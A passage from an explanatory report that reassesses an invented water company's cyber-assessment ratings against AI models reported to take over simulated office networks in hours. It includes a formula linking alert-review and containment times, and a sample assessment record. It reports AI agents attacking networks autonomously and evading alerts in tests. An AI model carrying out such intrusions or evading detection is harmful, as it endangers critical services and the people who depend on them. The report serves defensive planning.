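| B4.d Vulnerability management | Partially achieved | Partially achieved | Not achieved |
| C1.b Securing logs | Achieved | Partially achieved | Partially achieved |
| C1.c Generating alerts | Partially achieved | Partially achieved | Not achieved |
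| D1.a Response plan | Partially achieved | Partially achieved | Partially achieved |
| D1.b Response capability | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved |

AI-assisted attacks are now common enough that even the amber rating for understanding threat requires Marlbeck to know about them. Its threat analysis is five months old and doesn't mention them. Marlbeck uses this analysis to decide how quickly it must react, and the analysis is wrong about the speed of attacks. A lenient assessor might still leave the rating at amber because the attackers' methods are familiar.

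For vulnerability management, the assessor removes the 36-hour allowance for choosing a target, because agents can try many companies at once. That leaves 12 hours, but Marlbeck takes 48, so the red indicator about not mitigating externally exposed flaws "promptly" is now true. NCSC's December advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours, which KBY Technologies reported, supports this judgement.

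The monitoring rating is the most debatable. Marlbeck still reviews its logs "at regular intervals", so the amber statement is as true as it was in July. However, one of NCSC's red indicators is "Logs are monitored infrequently", and a review every 24 hours is infrequent when an attack takes 15.4 hours. Partial achievement should also bring a worthwhile benefit, and a 31% chance of stopping the intruder is a small benefit. The assessor therefore chooses red. Another assessor could defend amber, which is a good reason to include the calculation in the report.

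The ratings for both response outcomes stay the same. The plan still covers only familiar attacks, which the amber criteria allow even though the Astra models devised new techniques. Running the pumps by hand works whether the intruder took 42 hours or five, so D1.b is the only rating that stays green through both releases.

### Getting the odds back

For a 15.4-hour attack, Marlbeck can restore near-certainty by reviewing alerts more often. (15.4 − 8)/*R* must be at least 1, so the interval between reviews, *R*, must be 7.4 hours or less. A review at the start of each eight-hour shift gives only 93%, but four evenly spaced reviews a day are enough.

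Shortening the review interval alone cannot stop the 5.3-hour attack. Even if someone sees the alert the moment it appears, containment finishes 2.7 hours too late. A shorter review interval helps only once *D* is below 5.3 hours.

| Marlbeck's arrangements | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 24, *D* = 8 (now) | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| *R* = 6, *D* = 8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
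| Continuous review, *D* = 8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| *R* = 24, *D* = 1 | 100% | 60% | 18% |
| *R* = 4, *D* = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row shows a problem with rating outcomes one at a time. Monitoring logs "continuously in near real time" is a green indicator for C1.c, and Marlbeck's response capability is already green. Marlbeck could have both and still be too slow to stop the fastest attack, because the review interval falls under C1, containment falls under D1, and neither table limits their combined time.

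Containment within an hour is possible, at least for the first machines. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which testers from the US agency CISA attacked a water operator and a government body. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the water operator's staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government body, thousands of false alarms buried the real alerts and nobody responded, so its *R* in Marlbeck's formula would be infinite.

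Starks says the water operator then shut down the attempts, while IntelFusions says the testers eventually took over the Windows network at both organisations. Perhaps the organisers let the testers start again after they were caught. Either way, Marlbeck should count *D* until the intruder has lost all access, which may take much longer than disconnecting one computer.

To get from eight hours to one, Marlbeck would have to let the person on duty disconnect the office network before confirming the alert. Engineers would then lose working time to false alarms. They might accept one a month, but if there were one a day, whoever was on duty would soon stop disconnecting the network.

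### What the calculation leaves out

Some attacks raise no alert that an analyst would recognise. If half of all attacks are like this, the 31% chance falls to about 15%, and reviewing alerts more often can't bring the overall chance above 50%. Half is a reasonable figure to try because GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evasion in tests by Irregular, although that score isn't a proportion of real attacks. The 31% also falls if alerts come late. If the first visible sign comes five hours into a 15.4-hour attack, only 10.4 hours are left, and the chance is 2.4/24, or 10%.

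Defenders may also respond sooner than the formula assumes. Antivirus software can quarantine a program without waiting for the 9 o'clock review, an employee may report a strange login, and a supplier may phone with a warning. The formula therefore underestimates the defences of a company with good automatic responses.

These times may not apply to Marlbeck. The models started with better access than AISI intended, and Zorz reports that the simulation had a Windows protection for stored passwords turned off and lacked patches from September onwards. An attack on a better-protected network could take longer. AISI noted in July that its simulated networks had no penalty for setting off alerts. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would probably work more slowly and leave fewer traces, which would lengthen *T* but make it less safe to assume an early alert. Marlbeck's older equipment, however,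 might shorten *T*.

Finally, reviewing every 7.4 hours guarantees containment of a 15.4-hour run, but 15.4 hours is only GPT-6.2 Astra's median, and some of its runs were shorter.

The formula is therefore better at comparing arrangements than at predicting how often Marlbeck will stop an attack. It gives good reason to think that daily review was adequate for a 42.6-hour attack and is inadequate for a 15.4-hour one, but the 31% figure is much less reliable.

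### The record

The system overview in GovAssure's 55-page sample review report (2026) has fields for ownership, hosting, the CAF version and the target profile, but none for the assumed attacker or the AI models considered. The main additions in the one-page record below are those two fields and a condition for reopening the assessment.

The reopening condition comes from the formula. After its planned improvements, Marlbeck's *R + D* will be five hours, so the monitoring verdict holds until someone publishes a takeover faster than that. If the July record had included the same condition with the old figure of 32 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median would not have triggered it but GPT-6.2 Astra's would have, with no need to argue about whether the release was significant. The fastest known run takes only 18 minutes longer than the new five-hour figure, so the next release may well reopen the record.

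| Field | Entry (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Marlbeck Water (invented); supplies drinking water to 500,000 people |
| Assessment | CAF 4.0, six outcomes; 4 December 2026; replaces the September reassessment |
| Inside the boundary | Gateway, office network, control-room network, pump controllers |
| Outside the boundary | Billing website (no assessment yet); the assistant's model (supplier's duty under A4.a, version pinned) |
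| Models considered | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Threat assumption | Takes over the office network in 15.4 hours, or 5.3 at best; attacks a new gateway flaw within 12 hours; spends up to £20,000 and 50 hours per attempt |
| Targets missed | A2.b, B4.d and C1.c (not achieved) |
| Targets met | C1.b and D1.a (partially achieved); D1.b (achieved) |
| Weakest evidence | Times come from one simulated network, with safeguards off and nobody responding |
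| Actions by 31 January 2027 | Update the threat analysis. Disconnect the gateway within 12 hours of a serious announcement until a fix is in place. Review alerts every 4 hours, day and night. Let duty staff cut off the office network within 1 hour. Stop office administrators' accounts from logging in to the log server. |
| Response time (*R + D*) | 32 hours now; 5 hours after the actions |
| Advice to the regulator | Raise the B4.d target to "achieved" |
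| Who checks for new results | The regulator's analyst, after each major release |
| Reopen this record if | A published test shows a model taking over a comparable network in less than 5 hours, or Marlbeck's own *R + D* is above 5 hours after 31 January |
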